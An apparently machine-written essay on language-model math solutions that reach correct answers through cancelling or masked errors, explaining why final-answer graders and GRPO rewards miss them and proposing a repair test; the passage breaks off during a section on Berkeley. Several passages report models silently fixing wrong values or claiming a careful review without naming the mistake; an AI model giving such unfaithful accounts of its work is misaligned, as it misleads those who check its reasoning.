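# Right answers from cancelling errors, rounding and approximation in language-model derivations

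## What final-answer grading sees and misses

A derivation can contain mistakes and still end on the correct number. Two mistakes may offset each other, a later operation may remove the effect of one, or a rough estimate may round to the exact value. This happens to both students and language models. It has practical consequences for the models because the people who test and train them on mathematics mostly compare the last line of a solution with an answer key.

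Here is a small invented case. A school buys 6 atlases at 14 dollars each and 8 calculators at 7 dollars each. How much does it pay? Suppose a model writes:

> Step 1. The atlases cost 6 × 14 = 86 dollars.
> Step 2. The calculators cost 8 × 7 = 54 dollars.
> Step 3. The total is 86 + 54 = 140 dollars.
> Answer: 140 dollars

Both products are wrong. Six times 14 is 84, and eight times 7 is 56. The first line is 2 too high and the second is 2 too low, so the total is still 140, which is what the school owes. Correcting only the first line would make the total 138, and correcting only the second would make it 142. Errors that offset each other like this are called compensating errors.

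The grader in NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* keeps only the last 300 characters of a solution, because the longest answer in one popular problem set has 159. In its default mode, it finds the last "Answer:" and takes the rest of that line. It removes spaces and unit words such as "dollars", then checks whether the remaining text matches the reference answer exactly. For the atlas solution, it returns a score of 1.0, a verdict of "true" and the extracted answer, "140". The output doesn't include the 86 or the 54. The grader also discards everything to the left of the last equals sign, so a final line with a false equation, "Answer: 90 + 54 = 140 dollars", would get the same score.

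A second grader, in PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math*, is more flexible about the answer. With an optional package installed, it tests whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent. Its reasoning field records only whether the model wrote any reasoning text (1) or none (0).

### Extract, normalise, compare

The three numbered steps are a chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. Models write this way mainly because it improves their results, and the people running a test usually specify the layout. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave three frontier models 79 hard physics questions. They asked for numbered steps with one logical operation each, and for the final answer in a box so that a program could find it.

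Final-answer grading marks a solution right or wrong by comparing only its last result with a reference answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, divides this grading into extracting the answer, normalising it and testing it for equivalence. Most of the problems it reports come from notation. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number, but a program that compares strings may treat them as different. One audit in the survey rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and found that four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

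Checkers rarely accept a wrong final answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested two rule-based checkers and found that essentially every answer they accepted was right, while they recognised between 78% and 95% of the right answers, depending on the dataset. Exceptions occur when a checker has a tolerance, meaning that it accepts answers within a set distance of the reference. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker that accepts whole-number answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

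Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, handle the notation problem in different ways. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that the FrontierMath benchmark uses only problems whose answers are numbers or objects that a symbolic algebra library can represent. The paper's own benchmark of olympiad problems uses a language model to extract the answer and compare it with the key, which it does almost as reliably as a human marker. Both methods are ways of deciding whether two answers are the same.

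### Why people rely on it

Gupta and Joshi give three reasons why final-answer grading spread in reinforcement learning. It costs very little, it needs no human to read the working, and many researchers have assumed that a model cannot easily game it. In this training, a model writes several solutions to a problem, the grader scores each 1 or 0, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a model that popularised the approach, describes a mathematics reward that depends on a boxed final answer and correct formatting. The model's developers left out neural reward models, which are trained networks that score solutions, because they had seen models learn to exploit them.

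In GRPO, a widely used training procedure, the strength of the push on solution $i$ is its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the solution's reward, the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group of solutions to the same problem, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model writes four solutions to the atlas problem: a sound one, the one with two slips, and two with wrong totals. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. The sound solution and the flawed one therefore each get an advantage of about +1, so training reinforces "8 × 7 = 54" as strongly as the correct product.

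People also trust the check because it is objective, at least by comparison with marking the steps. In a pilot for the physics study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators mark 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. On which step the first error was in, they agreed 43% of the time. (Answer keys have their own faults. The same team judged the official answer wrong or unphysical for 16 of the 99 questions it reviewed closely.)

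### The derivation as a graph

Drawing the derivation as a graph, with an arrow from each value to any value the model computes from it, makes it easier to see what the check leaves out. In the atlas problem, the numbers 6, 14, 8 and 7 come from the question. The model computes 86 from 6 and 14, and 54 from 8 and 7, and then computes 140 from 86 and 54. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) points out that a model writes in order and each step can use only the question and earlier steps, so the arrows never form a loop.

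*DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2025) applies the same picture to mathematical reasoning in general, using a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a graph whose arrows never form a loop. The nodes are conclusions, and the arrows are the inferences that justify them. The source nodes come from the question, and a sink node, which has no arrows leading out, holds a final answer.

Final-answer grading checks only the final answer, so an earlier error can change the grade only if its effect reaches that answer. An irrelevant error is a false statement that the answer doesn't depend on. A masked error is in a step that the answer does depend on, but a later operation removes its effect. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates masking with a solution that finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only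 for |x|. In the atlas solution, both errors reach the answer, but they have opposite signs and offset each other.

A derivation whose steps all connect can still contain calculation errors. Zhang and colleagues define "perfect reasoning" as a derivation that ends on the right answer and in which every earlier node feeds into some later one. The atlas solution has this structure, but it fails their separate requirement that calculations be accurate.

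The graph also describes the written text, which may differ from what the model computed. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted wrong values in partial solutions, and some models called the value a typo and recomputed it. One model announced a careful review but never mentioned the mistake. So a written value may not follow from the values above it, even when the layout suggests it does.

### Steps, first errors and errors carried forward

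Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers have no agreed definition of a step. The checking prompt in *FAPO* (2025), a method for training models that accounts for flawed solutions, treats each paragraph as a step. For tracing errors, the most convenient unit is a single written operation that produces one new value or claim. This corresponds to one node of the graph and the arrows leading into it.

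Yeadon and colleagues count the earliest step that asserts something false as the first error, even if the model later repairs the mistake or a different mistake decides the answer. In an example from their instructions, a solution misreads a height R as 2R in step 2, then separately uses a wrong displacement in step 7 that determines the result. The first error is still step 2. This rule spares annotators an unreliable judgement about causes, but it discards information that matters for cancellation. The atlas solution would be labelled "step 1", which doesn't show that a second slip undid the first.

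An error carried forward, a term used in exam marking, is a wrong value that later steps use correctly. Under Cambridge International's *Science mark scheme terms for teachers*, a pupil who carries a wrong value into later working can still earn marks for that working, so that one mistake is not penalised twice. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for models. A native error is wrong in itself, while an "accumulation error" is a valid step with at least one incorrect premise. By these definitions, steps 1 and 2 of the atlas solution are native errors and step 3 is an accumulation error, even though step 3 states the right total.

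### What counts as a false positive

A solution with a correct final answer and flawed reasoning is usually called a false positive, though *FAPO* calls it a "flawed positive". Confusingly, work on answer checkers uses "false positive" for a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive too. A checker can therefore have perfect precision on final answers and still pass every solution like the atlas one.

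People who use the term for flawed reasoning still differ on which flaws count. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, count jumps in reasoning, logical errors, calculation errors and conceptual errors, but let annotators ignore minor errors that do not affect the answer. The auditing prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) is stricter and also counts random guessing and skipped steps.

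| Source | Does leaving out a needed step count? | Does a false statement with no effect on the answer count? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, if the step is essential | Annotators may ignore it if minor |
| *Beyond Correctness* | Yes | Yes |
| Mang and colleagues | Yes, when the answer appears from nowhere | Yes |
| Yeadon and colleagues | No, unless the solution also asserts something false | Yes |

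Some of these rules are unclear about slips that cancel. Wang and colleagues explicitly include calculation errors that other errors may offset. But the two slips in the atlas solution together do not affect the answer, so one careful annotator could dismiss them as minor while another, following the same instructions, marks them as errors.

Exam boards face a similar problem. Cambridge International tells physics markers that a pupil will very occasionally reach a correct answer by an entirely wrong approach, and should not get the answer marks when this happens. A correct numerical answer with no working gets full marks, so a pupil who used a wrong approach can lose marks by showing it.

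An accidentally correct solution has the right final answer despite an error in its derivation that should have made the result wrong or unsupported. The errors of interest are in the written arithmetic, algebra, counting or approximation. The term excludes solutions where the model jumps to a memorised answer, because the written working did not produce the number, and solutions that merely omit a proof, because they may contain no false statement.

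Strong models make simple mistakes. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports on 20 draft solutions that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced for one part of a physics olympiad problem. Five were wrong, and in all five the model had added a minus sign while copying an earlier result. Each of those slips made the answer wrong, but a second stray minus sign in the right place would have cancelled it. Yeadon and colleagues found a case where a frontier model put the same wrong factor into both halves of a calculation. The factor could only be +1 or −1, so multiplying the halves turned it into 1 and the final expression was correct. A poor approximation can also leave the final answer correct. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model evaluated a sum as 3.31758 when it is about 3.847, but the problem needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 in both cases.

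A grader's overall score does not show whether it misses errors in solutions with right answers. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how well a checker that only compares final answers would detect flawed solutions in their collection. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on flawed and on clean solutions, was 0.888. That was higher than the average for the eight language models they tested as monitors, even when those models had the reference answer. The checker caught every solution with a wrong answer but none of the 24 with a right answer and an error in the working. Anyone who grades or audits solutions this way needs to know how often a flawed derivation produces the right number, and how to detect this from the written steps or from the final answers alone.

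## Testing whether errors in a solution cancelled

When a solution with two errors reaches the right answer, the errors may have cancelled, or neither may have affected the answer. A reviewer can distinguish these cases with the repair test, which involves correcting the errors one at a time and then together, and recomputing the answer each time.

### The procedure

1. List every false step.
2. Replay the text with its errors left in. If the stated computations do not give the stated answer, the case is a restoration error and the test stops here.
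3. Repair each error alone, then all of them together, recomputing everything downstream each time.

The list of errors has to continue past the first one, or it will miss the second error in a cancelling pair. Most earlier labelling schemes stopped at the first error, according to *Beyond the First Error* (2025). *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a dataset that drops every step after the first wrong one, because it is unclear how to label errors carried forward.

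Errors carried forward don't belong on the list, because they will change anyway when the reviewer recomputes them. In exploratory work, Yeadon and colleagues sensibly count a false claim made along the way as an error, but not an approach that was tried and dropped.

### A worked example

How many integers from 1 to 60 are divisible by 2, 3 or 5? The usual method is to count the multiples of each number and add the counts, which gives 30 + 20 + 12 = 62. This counts the multiples of 6, 10 and 15 more than once, so we subtract 10 + 6 + 4 = 20. That removes the multiples of 30 one time too many, so we add back 2. The total is 62 − 20 + 2 = 44.

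Now suppose a model writes:

> Step 1. 60/2 + 60/3 + 60/5 = 30 + 20 + 12 = 62.
> Step 2. For the overlaps, 60/6 = 10, 60/10 = 6 and 60/15 = 2, so the total is 10 + 6 + 2 = 18.
> Step 3. The count is 62 − 18 = 44.
> Answer: 44

The list has two entries. Step 2 takes 60/15 as 2 when it is 4, and step 3 leaves out the final + 2. In the replay, 10 + 6 + 2 does make 18, and 62 − 18 does make 44, so the written working leads to the written answer. The repairs then give:

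| Repaired | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 − 18 | 44 |
| Only the omission | 62 − 18 + 2 | 46 |
| Only the division | 62 − 20 | 42 |
| Both | 62 − 20 + 2 | 44 |

The division slip makes the count 2 too high and the omission makes it 2 too low, so the two errors cancel. The test also settles how to apply Wang and colleagues' rule about minor errors, since each slip changes the answer by itself.

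A reviewer who notices only the missing + 2 will fix it, get 46, and may well conclude that the fix was wrong. *Debugging the Undebuggable* (Al-Bataineh) describes the same problem in automatic program repair. A correct fix can expose a second fault that makes the program fail its tests, so the repair tool discards the fix.

### Definitions from the results

Let $E$ be the full list of errors, $a$ the correct answer, and $A(S)$ the answer after repairing the errors in a set $S$. For a solution that passes both final-answer grading and the replay, $A(\varnothing) = a$. Repairing every error should also give $A(E) = a$. If it doesn't, the reviewer has missed an error or repaired one badly, or the reference answer is wrong.

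| Kind of error | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| Compensating | Repairing any one error of the group makes the answer wrong. Repairing the whole group makes it right again. |
| Masked | Repairing the error changes a value on the way to the answer, but a later operation removes the difference. |
| Irrelevant | Repairing the error changes nothing that the answer depends on. |
| Restoration | The replay fails, because a correct value stands where the stated computation would have given a different one. |

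The final number alone can't separate masked errors from irrelevant ones, since it stays right in both cases. The reviewer has to check whether any path in the derivation leads from the error to the answer. A quick way is to put an arbitrary number in place of the wrong value and see whether the answer moves. (A later multiplication by zero defeats this shortcut.)

A slight change to the example gives a restoration error. The model still takes 60/15 as 2, but then writes 10 + 6 + 2 = 20 and finishes with 62 − 20 + 2 = 44. The sum is false, yet 20 is the right total for the overlaps. The replay keeps the wrong division and recomputes every line that shows a right value, so it gets 18 and then 46 instead of 44. The model may have worked out 4 and mistyped it, remembered the total, or made an addition error of exactly the right size, but the text alone doesn't show which.

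### Hard cases

In the |x| example, correcting the sign changes x from −5 to 5 but leaves the answer at 5, so the absolute value masks the error. Counting the values below a threshold can also mask an error. In one physics problem from Yeadon and colleagues' collection, a model had to count the values in a spectrum below 14. It wrongly argued that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

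A step that hides an error can itself be unjustified. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) reproduces DeepSeek V3's solution to a question about fruit prices. An orange and a pear cost 120 dollars together, the pear costs 90, and a banana costs the difference between the two fruits' prices. The model subtracted in the wrong order and got −60 for the banana. It wrote that a price can't be negative, changed the sign without justification, and reached the expected total of 24,000 dollars for 200 bananas and 400 oranges. Correcting the order of subtraction leaves the total at 24,000. Removing only the sign change makes the bananas cost −12,000 and the total 0. Errors compensate only if correcting either one alone gives a wrong total, so the sign change here only masks the subtraction error.

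A mistake that the model later corrects openly doesn't affect the replay's result. If the model writes "60/15 = 2" and then "no, that should be 4", the replay follows the correction because it is part of the stated computation, and nothing later uses the 2. Graders treat such a solution differently depending on their purpose. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research problems, accepts an otherwise complete answer whose intermediate error the model explicitly corrected, but rejects an answer with an unresolved contradiction in a required argument. *Beyond the First Error* labels the correcting step as correct. Yeadon and colleagues would still record the original slip as the first error.

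The list in stage 1 needs care because a change of sign convention can look like a pair of cancelling errors. Suppose someone throws a ball upwards at 15 metres per second, and the question is how fast it is moving after 2 seconds, taking gravity as 10. A model that has used up as positive writes that down is now positive, and correctly calculates −15 + 10 × 2 = 5. A reviewer who overlooks the change may list two sign errors, one on the 15 and one on the 10. Changing either sign alone gives a speed of 35 and changing both gives 5, which is the pattern compensating errors produce, even though the solution has no errors. The repair test classifies mistakes that someone has already established, so it can't show that a step was false. *PHYRD* had a real case of this kind, in which a problem's wording allowed derivatives with respect to either N or its logarithm. Its graders accepted both, provided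 that the convention was stated and used consistently.

In the next case the formula is right, but its explanation may be wrong. The border of an n × n grid has 4(n − 1) cells for n ≥ 2. The explanation is valid if it counts each corner only with the side that starts there, going clockwise, so that each side contributes n − 1 cells. But a model's output might instead state that a side is n − 1 cells long and that no two sides share a cell. Both statements are false, because a side has n cells and neighbouring sides share a corner. For n = 5 the right count is 16. Correcting only the length gives 4 × 5 = 20, correcting only the overlap gives 16 − 4 = 12, and correcting both gives 20 − 4 = 16, so the two errors cancel. If the output gives 4(n − 1) with no explanation, the step is unsupported, but the reviewer has no false statement to correct.

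Sometimes the result depends on how the reviewer counts the errors. Suppose a model calculating the area of a rectangle 8 metres long and 5 metres wide swaps the two numbers before multiplying. Counted as one error, the swap is masked, because the product is 40 either way. Counted as two wrong measurements, it is a compensating pair, because correcting only the length gives 64 and correcting only the width gives 25. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce discuss a similar fault in *The Theory of Composite Faults*, in a program that should exchange two variables. The faulty code differs from the correct code in two places, but the two changes are intertwined in the instructions the computer runs. They treat such inseparable faults as one fault. That seems right for the rectangle too, since the model made one mistake about which number was which.

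Suppose the model in the divisibility example makes a third error by calling 15 prime in passing. Repairing that remark leaves the answer at 44, and the other two errors behave as before, so those two cancel and the third is irrelevant. A different solution might take 60/2 as 31 and 60/15 as 3, and leave out the final + 2, which also gives 63 − 19 = 44. Repairing one of these errors gives 43, 43 or 46, and repairing two gives 42, 45 or 45. Only repairing all three gives 44 again, so the three errors cancel together but no two of them cancel alone.

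With four or more errors, repairing each one alone and then all of them together is no longer enough to show which errors cancelled each other. Errors with effects of +2, −2, +5 and −5 cancel in two separate pairs, while errors with effects of +1, +2, +3 and −6 cancel only as a group, but in both cases every single repair gives a wrong answer and the full repair gives the right one. The reviewer has to try combinations of repairs, and $n$ errors have $2^n - 1$ of them, or 15 for four errors.

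Two errors can also cancel inside a solution whose final answer is wrong. If the original solution had ended with 62 − 18 = 34, correcting only that subtraction would give the correct answer, 44, and the solution would look fully corrected with the two cancelling errors still in it.

### Reachability, infection and propagation

Software testers call this problem coincidental correctness, which occurs when a test runs the defective part of a program and the output is still right. In *PIE* (1992), Voas proposed estimating how likely a piece of code is to run, to affect the program's data, and to affect its output through that data. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) uses a closely related model, in which a failure is visible only if the test reaches the fault (reachability), the fault makes the program's state wrong (infection), and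 the wrong state changes the output (propagation).

In weak coincidental correctness, the test reaches the fault but the program's state never becomes wrong. For example, a program that should return the median of three numbers returns y instead of x in one branch. With the inputs 3, 3 and 5, it runs the faulty line, but x and y are both 3, so the state stays correct. With 2, 1 and 3, it returns 1 instead of 2. In strong coincidental correctness, the state does become wrong, but the error disappears before the output, usually because a later operation loses information.

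A written solution is like one run of a program on one input. Masked errors correspond to strong coincidental correctness, in which a program's internal state becomes wrong but its output is still correct. For example, a sign error in x doesn't affect |x|. Compensating errors also correspond to strong coincidental correctness, but in their case a second error removes the effect of the first. *FLIMs* (2025), a paper on locating faults, notes that two error states can neutralise each other in this way and leave a correct result.

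Weak coincidental correctness corresponds to a wrong rule that happens to give the right value, such as finding the area of a 2 × 2 square by adding its length and width. Yeadon and colleagues found a real example in a model's answer to a question about whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when the player fits a mute. The answer was that the frequency falls because the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the frequency does fall. Correcting such a step changes no value, so the error isn't masked, as there was never a wrong value to hide. The error is still relevant because the answer depends on the step.

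Telling the weak form from the strong one requires checking intermediate values. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) does this for a test suite that caught five planted faults and missed five. It replays each test on the correct and the faulty program and compares their full internal states after every step. Three of the missed faults computed the same result as the correct code, and the other two changed the internal state without any visible effect. A reviewer can also compare a model's solution with a worked solution step by step, but only if both use the same method.

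*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) uses a version of the model with a fourth condition, revealability, which requires a test to check the part of the result that went wrong. In the paper's example, a planted fault wrongly deactivates a customer's membership after a payment. The test checks the payment and the remaining balance but not the membership, so it passes. Final-answer grading can similarly miss an error when a question asks for two quantities and the reference answer contains only one.

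Papers on this subject use "masking" in different senses. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of error-tolerant computing, splits a computation into two parts and calls a fault in the first part masked if the second part still produces an acceptable output, as in the |x| case. Gopinath and colleagues use "fault masking" when several faults interact to produce the expected value, which is closer to compensating errors. For Al-Bataineh, one fault masks another when, for example, it crashes the program before the other has a visible effect.

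### Dziri's node categories

A scheme designed for language models comes from Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*. They gave GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 multiplication problems, logic puzzles and a number-selection problem, each with a known step-by-step algorithm. The algorithm produces a correct graph of intermediate values, and they compared it with the graph in the model's written working. At each node they checked whether the value matched the correct graph, and whether it followed from the inputs and operation that the model had written. This gives four categories:

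- A node is fully correct if it and all its ancestors have right values and right computations.
- A local error has right inputs but a wrong computation.
- A propagation error has a right computation but at least one wrong input.
- A restoration error has a right value but a wrong computation.

Restoration errors were common in the puzzles and the number-selection problem. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had memorised results, and they drew the same conclusion from multiplication, where 82.3% of the right answers in one setting had an error somewhere in the graph.

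Arcuschin and colleagues later used "restoration error" more broadly, for any mistake that a model silently corrects in a later step. In their main example, GPT-4o has to work out how many bananas are in a basket, given that someone has eaten 70 and the basket holds twice as many. It writes y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is 0. Two steps later it writes y = 2 × 70 = 140 without comment and goes on to the right answer. By Dziri and colleagues' definition, the 140 is not a restoration error, because it follows from 2 × 70. The false equation is irrelevant to the repair test, since no later step uses it.

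### Where the two schemes disagree

| Case | Software-testing model | Dziri's category for the node with the right value |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a 2 × 2 square as 2 + 2 = 4 | Weak coincidental correctness | Fully correct |
| x = −5, then \|x\| = 5 | Strong coincidental correctness | Propagation error |
| 62 − 18 = 44, with the final + 2 missing | Strong coincidental correctness | Propagation error |
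| 10 + 6 + 2 = 20 | No counterpart | Restoration error |

The square counts as fully correct because Dziri and colleagues check only whether a computation gives the right result for the operation that the language model wrote, and 2 + 2 is 4. They don't check whether adding was the right operation. For the same reason, their scheme labels the division slip in the divisibility example as a local error but has no label for the missing + 2. In the software model, by contrast, a wrong rule counts as a fault even when its output is right.

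Restoration errors have no counterpart in the software model because a computer executes its code. A program that adds 10, 6 and 2 gets 18, but a language model can write any number after the equals sign, so the repair test needs a replay before the repairs.

Both schemes group compensating errors with masked errors, and only the separate repairs distinguish them. Dziri and colleagues' definitions also leave some lines without a category and put others in two. In the atlas problem, "86 + 54 = 141" would fit none of the four categories, because its inputs, computation and value would all be wrong. "6 + 14 = 84" fits two, because its inputs and value are right but its computation is wrong. Anyone who programs these categories has to add rules for such lines.

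## Slips that cancel: signs, counts and repeated factors

Whether two slips can cancel depends on the operations that lead from them to the answer. Two sign errors in the same product cancel whatever the numbers are. Two counting errors in a sum cancel only if they are equal in size and opposite in direction. A spurious factor of 2 cancels only if the derivation also drops a factor of 2 elsewhere.

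### Signs

A sign error multiplies a quantity by −1. Common sources are subtracting in the wrong order, moving a term across an equals sign, and swapping the limits of an integral. Multiplication and division preserve the factor of −1, so a second sign error later in the same chain cancels it. In a sum, sign errors on two different terms may not cancel. For example, 12 − 5 + 3 is 10, but flipping the signs of both the 5 and the 3 gives 12 + 5 − 3 = 14.

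Suppose a model has to find the area under the curve x·e^(−x) between 0 and 1. Integration by parts, which trades one integral for an easier one, needs an antiderivative of e^(−x). That antiderivative is −e^(−x), so

$$\int_0^1 x e^{-x}\,dx = \left[-x e^{-x}\right]_0^1 + \int_0^1 e^{-x}\,dx = -\frac{1}{e} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) = 1 - \frac{2}{e} \approx 0.264$$

The model writes:

> Step 1. An antiderivative of e^(−x) is e^(−x).
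> Step 2. Integration by parts gives 1/e minus the integral of e^(−x) from 0 to 1.
> Step 3. That integral is 1 − 1/e, so the result is 2/e − 1 ≈ −0.264.
> Step 4. An area is positive, so the answer is 0.264.

Two things in the text show this. Step 3 contradicts step 1, because the antiderivative in step 1 would make the remaining integral 1/e − 1, a negative number. Step 4 also changes the sign because the answer should be positive. The area is positive here, so the minus sign proves that something went wrong earlier, but not that the sign is the only error. If the model had used its wrong antiderivative in step 3 as well, it would have got 1/e − (1/e − 1) = 1, which would have passed the same check despite being nearly four times the correct value.

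Under the repair test, this is a masked error rather than a compensating pair, for the same reason as the negative banana price. Correcting step 1 alone gives +0.264, which step 4 then leaves unchanged.

A compensating pair needs a second slip that flips the sign whether or not the result is negative. Suppose the model writes the antiderivative of x·e^(−x) as (x + 1)e^(−x) instead of −(x + 1)e^(−x), and then subtracts the value at 1 from the value at 0, which is the wrong order. It gets 1 − 0.736 = 0.264. Correcting only one of these slips gives −0.264. This version is harder to catch because no negative number appears. The reviewer has to differentiate (x + 1)e^(−x) and see that the result is −x·e^(−x).

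### Counts

When a solution adds up several counts, an item counted twice can make up for an item left out. How many two-digit numbers contain at least one 7? There are ten from 70 to 79, and eight others that end in 7, which makes 18. Suppose a model writes:

> Step 1. The numbers 70 to 79 have a 7 in the tens place. That makes 10.
> Step 2. The numbers 27, 37, 47, 57, 67, 77, 87 and 97 end in 7. That makes 8.
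> Step 3. The total is 10 + 8 = 18.

The model has counted 77 twice and missed 17. Correcting only the omission would give a total of 19, and correcting only the repetition would give a total of 17. The errors are visible only because the model wrote out the list. If it had instead written "eight more numbers end in 7", the statement would have been true, and readers could not have told from the text which eight numbers it had counted.

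Counting slips cancel fairly easily in a sum because so many of them are errors of exactly one, but they rarely cancel in a product. A board with 8 rows and 8 columns has 64 squares, but counting one row too many and one column too few gives 9 × 7 = 63. In general, (a + 1)(b − 1) equals ab only when b = a + 1, in which case the slips just swap the two numbers.

Off-by-one errors also come in pairs when a model mixes up two methods. To count the multiples of 3 between 20 and 50, subtract the first (21) from the last (48), divide by 3 to get 9, and add 1 to get 10. Suppose a model instead takes 18 as the first multiple in the range and gives the count as (48 − 18)/3 = 10. It starts one multiple too early and does not add 1. Correcting only the starting point gives 9, and correcting only the missing 1 gives 11.

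But the same arithmetic is correct if the model describes 18 as the last multiple *before* the range, because counting steps of 3 from there counts each multiple in the range once, with nothing to add. The numbers are identical in both versions, so the reviewer has to read the words around the calculation.

### Factors

A lost or spurious factor of 2 is easy to produce. Triangles have a half in their area formula, sheets have two sides, and people confuse a radius with a diameter. Suppose a triangular sail has a base of 6 metres and a height of 4 metres, and a crew wants to coat both sides with a liquid that covers 3 square metres per litre. One side has an area of 12 square metres, so they need 24/3 = 8 litres. A model writes:

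> Step 1. The area of the sail is 6 × 4 = 24 square metres.
> Step 2. The crew needs 24/3 = 8 litres.

The model forgot the half in the area formula, which doubled the area, and then forgot the second side, which halved the result. Correcting only the area gives 4 litres, and correcting only the number of sides gives 16. A reviewer can catch the missing side by comparing the solution with the question, because the working never uses the words "both sides". A reviewer can also check a named value, such as "the area of the sail", without following the rest of the solution. Checking the units doesn't help, because a factor of 2 has no units.

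The two slips cancel only if they act on the same quantity. If the crew also needed 1 extra square metre of coating on each side for a patch, the right total would be 2 × (12 + 1) = 26 square metres, but the model's two slips would give 24 + 1 = 25. Powers also change the size of a slip. Using the diameter as the radius makes a circle's area 4 times too large, so dropping one factor of 2 elsewhere would still leave the answer twice what it should be.

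### Independent slips and slips with a common cause

The slips in the atlas problem are independent. Taking 6 × 14 as 86 didn't make the model likely to take 8 × 7 as 54, and both just happened to be out by 2. Other pairs of slips share a cause because the model uses the same wrong fact or formula in two places.

Another way to count the multiples of 3 between 20 and 50 is to subtract the number of positive multiples up to 20 from the number up to 50, which gives 16 − 6 = 10. A model that wrongly includes 0 in both counts gets 17 − 7, which is still 10. The two errors would also cancel for any other range of positive numbers.

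The repeated wrong factor that Yeadon and colleagues found in a physics solution is a real example. The problem asked for a "higher central charge", a number that physicists use to characterise certain quantum systems. The system had two sectors, and each contributed a Gauss sum, which adds up complex numbers of size 1. The formula for a Gauss sum contains a Jacobi symbol, written like a fraction in brackets. For an odd number $n$, the symbol $\left(\frac{a}{n}\right)$ is always +1, −1 or 0, and symbols with the same $n$ multiply:

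$$\left(\frac{ab}{n}\right) = \left(\frac{a}{n}\right)\left(\frac{b}{n}\right)$$

Each sector should have had the symbol $\left(\frac{4N}{n}\right)$, with $N = N_1$ in one sector and $N = N_2$ in the other. Since 4 is 2 squared, this is the same as $\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)$. The model wrote $\left(\frac{2N}{n}\right)$, which brings in a spurious $\left(\frac{2}{n}\right)$. Multiplying the sectors gives

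$$\left(\frac{2N_1}{n}\right)\left(\frac{2N_2}{n}\right) = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^2\left(\frac{N_1N_2}{n}\right) = \left(\frac{N_1N_2}{n}\right)$$

which is the correct final expression. With $n = 5$, $N_1 = 3$ and $N_2 = 4$, the values are:

| | Sector with N₁ = 3 | Sector with N₂ = 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct symbol | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Model's symbol | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Both sectors have the wrong sign, so the product is right. As with the swapped sides of the rectangle, the label depends on how the reviewer counts the errors. If the reviewer counts two, they compensate, because correcting only one sector gives +1. Correcting the formula everywhere still gives −1, so a reviewer who counts one error would call it masked. The second description seems better to methodical readers, since the model used one wrong formula twice.

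Calculating one sector directly would reveal this slip, but comparing the two sectors would not, because they agree. For $N = 1$ and $n = 5$, the Gauss sum has only two terms, 1 and $i$, so it equals $1 + i$. With the wrong symbol, the formula gives $-1 - i$.

Slips with a common cause cancel more reliably than independent ones, partly because the model only has to make one mistake. If it makes a certain kind of mistake in 1 solution out of 50, two independent mistakes of that kind will occur together in roughly 1 out of 2,500, and most of those pairs won't cancel. Slips with a common cause also match in size automatically. If a solution subtracts one measurement from another and they are out by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the difference is out by $\delta_1 - \delta_2$, which is zero only by luck if the errors are independent. If both are out by the same $\delta$, the difference is exactly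 right, however large $\delta$ is. A wrong conversion factor cancels in a ratio in the same way.

However, whether errors with a common cause cancel depends on the structure of the problem. Adding the two measurements would double the shared error instead of removing it. A spurious factor that enters a product twice gets squared, which is harmless for −1 but turns 2 into 4. In the integral above, using the wrong antiderivative twice leaves one part of the result correct, because two sign errors cancel there, but flips the sign of the other part, where the error enters only once. Errors with a common cause therefore cancel reliably in some problems and never in others, whereas independent slips cancel occasionally in many kinds of problem.

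### Berkeley's twofold mistake

The most famous claim about compensating errors comes from *The Analyst* (1734), in which the philosopher George Berkeley attacked the calculus of Newton and Leibniz. He accepted its results but argued that mathematicians reached them by making two mistakes that cancelled.

His example is finding the subtangent of the parabola y² = px, where p is a constant. The subtangent is the distance along the axis from the point directly below the point of contact to the point where the tangent crosses the axis. Mathematicians took a tiny step along the curve, dx across and dy up, and treated it as a piece of the tangent. Similar triangles then gave a subtangent of y·dx/dy. To find dx/dy, they used the rule 2y·dy = p·dx, which leaves out a term dy².

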